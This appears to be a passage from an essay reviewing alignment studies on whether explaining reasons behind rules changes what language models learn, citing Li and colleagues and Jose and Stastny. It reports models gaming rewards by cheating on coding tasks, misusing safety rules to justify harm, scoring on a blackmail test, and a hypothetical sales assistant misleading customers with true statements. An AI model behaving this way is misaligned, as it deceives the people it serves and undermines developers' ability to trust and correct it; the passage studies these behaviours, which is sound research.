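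Li and colleagues also tested whether explanations do more than extra detail would. They wrote three versions of a specification with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third, as long as the second, divided them into narrower rules. Both longer versions reduced misconduct. They differed more in how often the models misused their safety rules to justify a harmful act. For Qwen2.5-32B, this happened 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with narrower rules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

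This comparison is better controlled than the one in *Teaching Claude Why* because it matches the amount of text. It also bears closely on what reasons are supposed to do. A sales assistant that knew only the rule "state the refund policy correctly" could answer a question about a kettle by saying, truthfully, that clearance items are not refundable, and let the customer wrongly conclude that the kettle is not refundable. An assistant that knew the rule exists to keep customers from being misled would have less room to do this.

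### Endorsing a reason without learning from it

Jose and Stastny's main experiment is a reason for caution about all of these results. They had shown that a sentence in the prompt could stop cheating from turning into wider misconduct. They then tried to teach Llama-3.3-70B the same idea beforehand, using about 56,000 documents arguing that reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws.

The model accepted this by ordinary standards. It spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended its view in debates and rated its own cheating more highly. But after reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, it behaved worse elsewhere than models that had never read the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for the others. Some of the increase, mainly in the blackmail test, appeared before it learned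 to cheat, but the result was much the same without that test.

The method did have an effect with other documents, which said that models that cheat tend to judge actions by their consequences. A model that read these and then learned to cheat started to reason that way. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one, such as the link between cheating and general bad character the model had presumably absorbed in pretraining. They tested only one model and one set of coding problems, and far more documents might have broken that link. Even so, the model's agreement with a reason was a poor guide to what it would learn from later rewards.

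This matters for the sales assistant because developers would probably check its understanding by asking it why deceiving customers is wrong. It might answer fluently, but its answer might have little influence on what it learned from its next thousand scores.

Better conduct in new situations is stronger evidence that a model has learned why its conduct was wrong than a fluent explanation is. If researchers hold the replies fixed and change only the words that accompany them, and the model then behaves differently in other situations, the words must have taught it something the replies did not. But the model may have learned only a more accurate description of which acts to avoid. To treat a fact as a reason, it would also have to respond properly when the fact is absent or when something outweighs it.

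None of these studies directly tested whether the reasons given in comments change what a model learns, though the cheese experiment came close. Researchers could train two copies of an assistant on the same honest replies with the same scores but different comments. For one copy, the comments would say that customers are entitled to the truth, and for the other, that lies lead to complaints. Researchers could then test both with a customer who is leaving the country and will never complain. If the copies behaved differently, the reasons would have affected what they learned. In a second test, a manager could ask the assistant to play a dishonest salesman in a staff exercise where everyone knows the refund policy, so a false answer would deceive nobody. An assistant that had learned why the kettle lie was wrong should be willing to give that answer.
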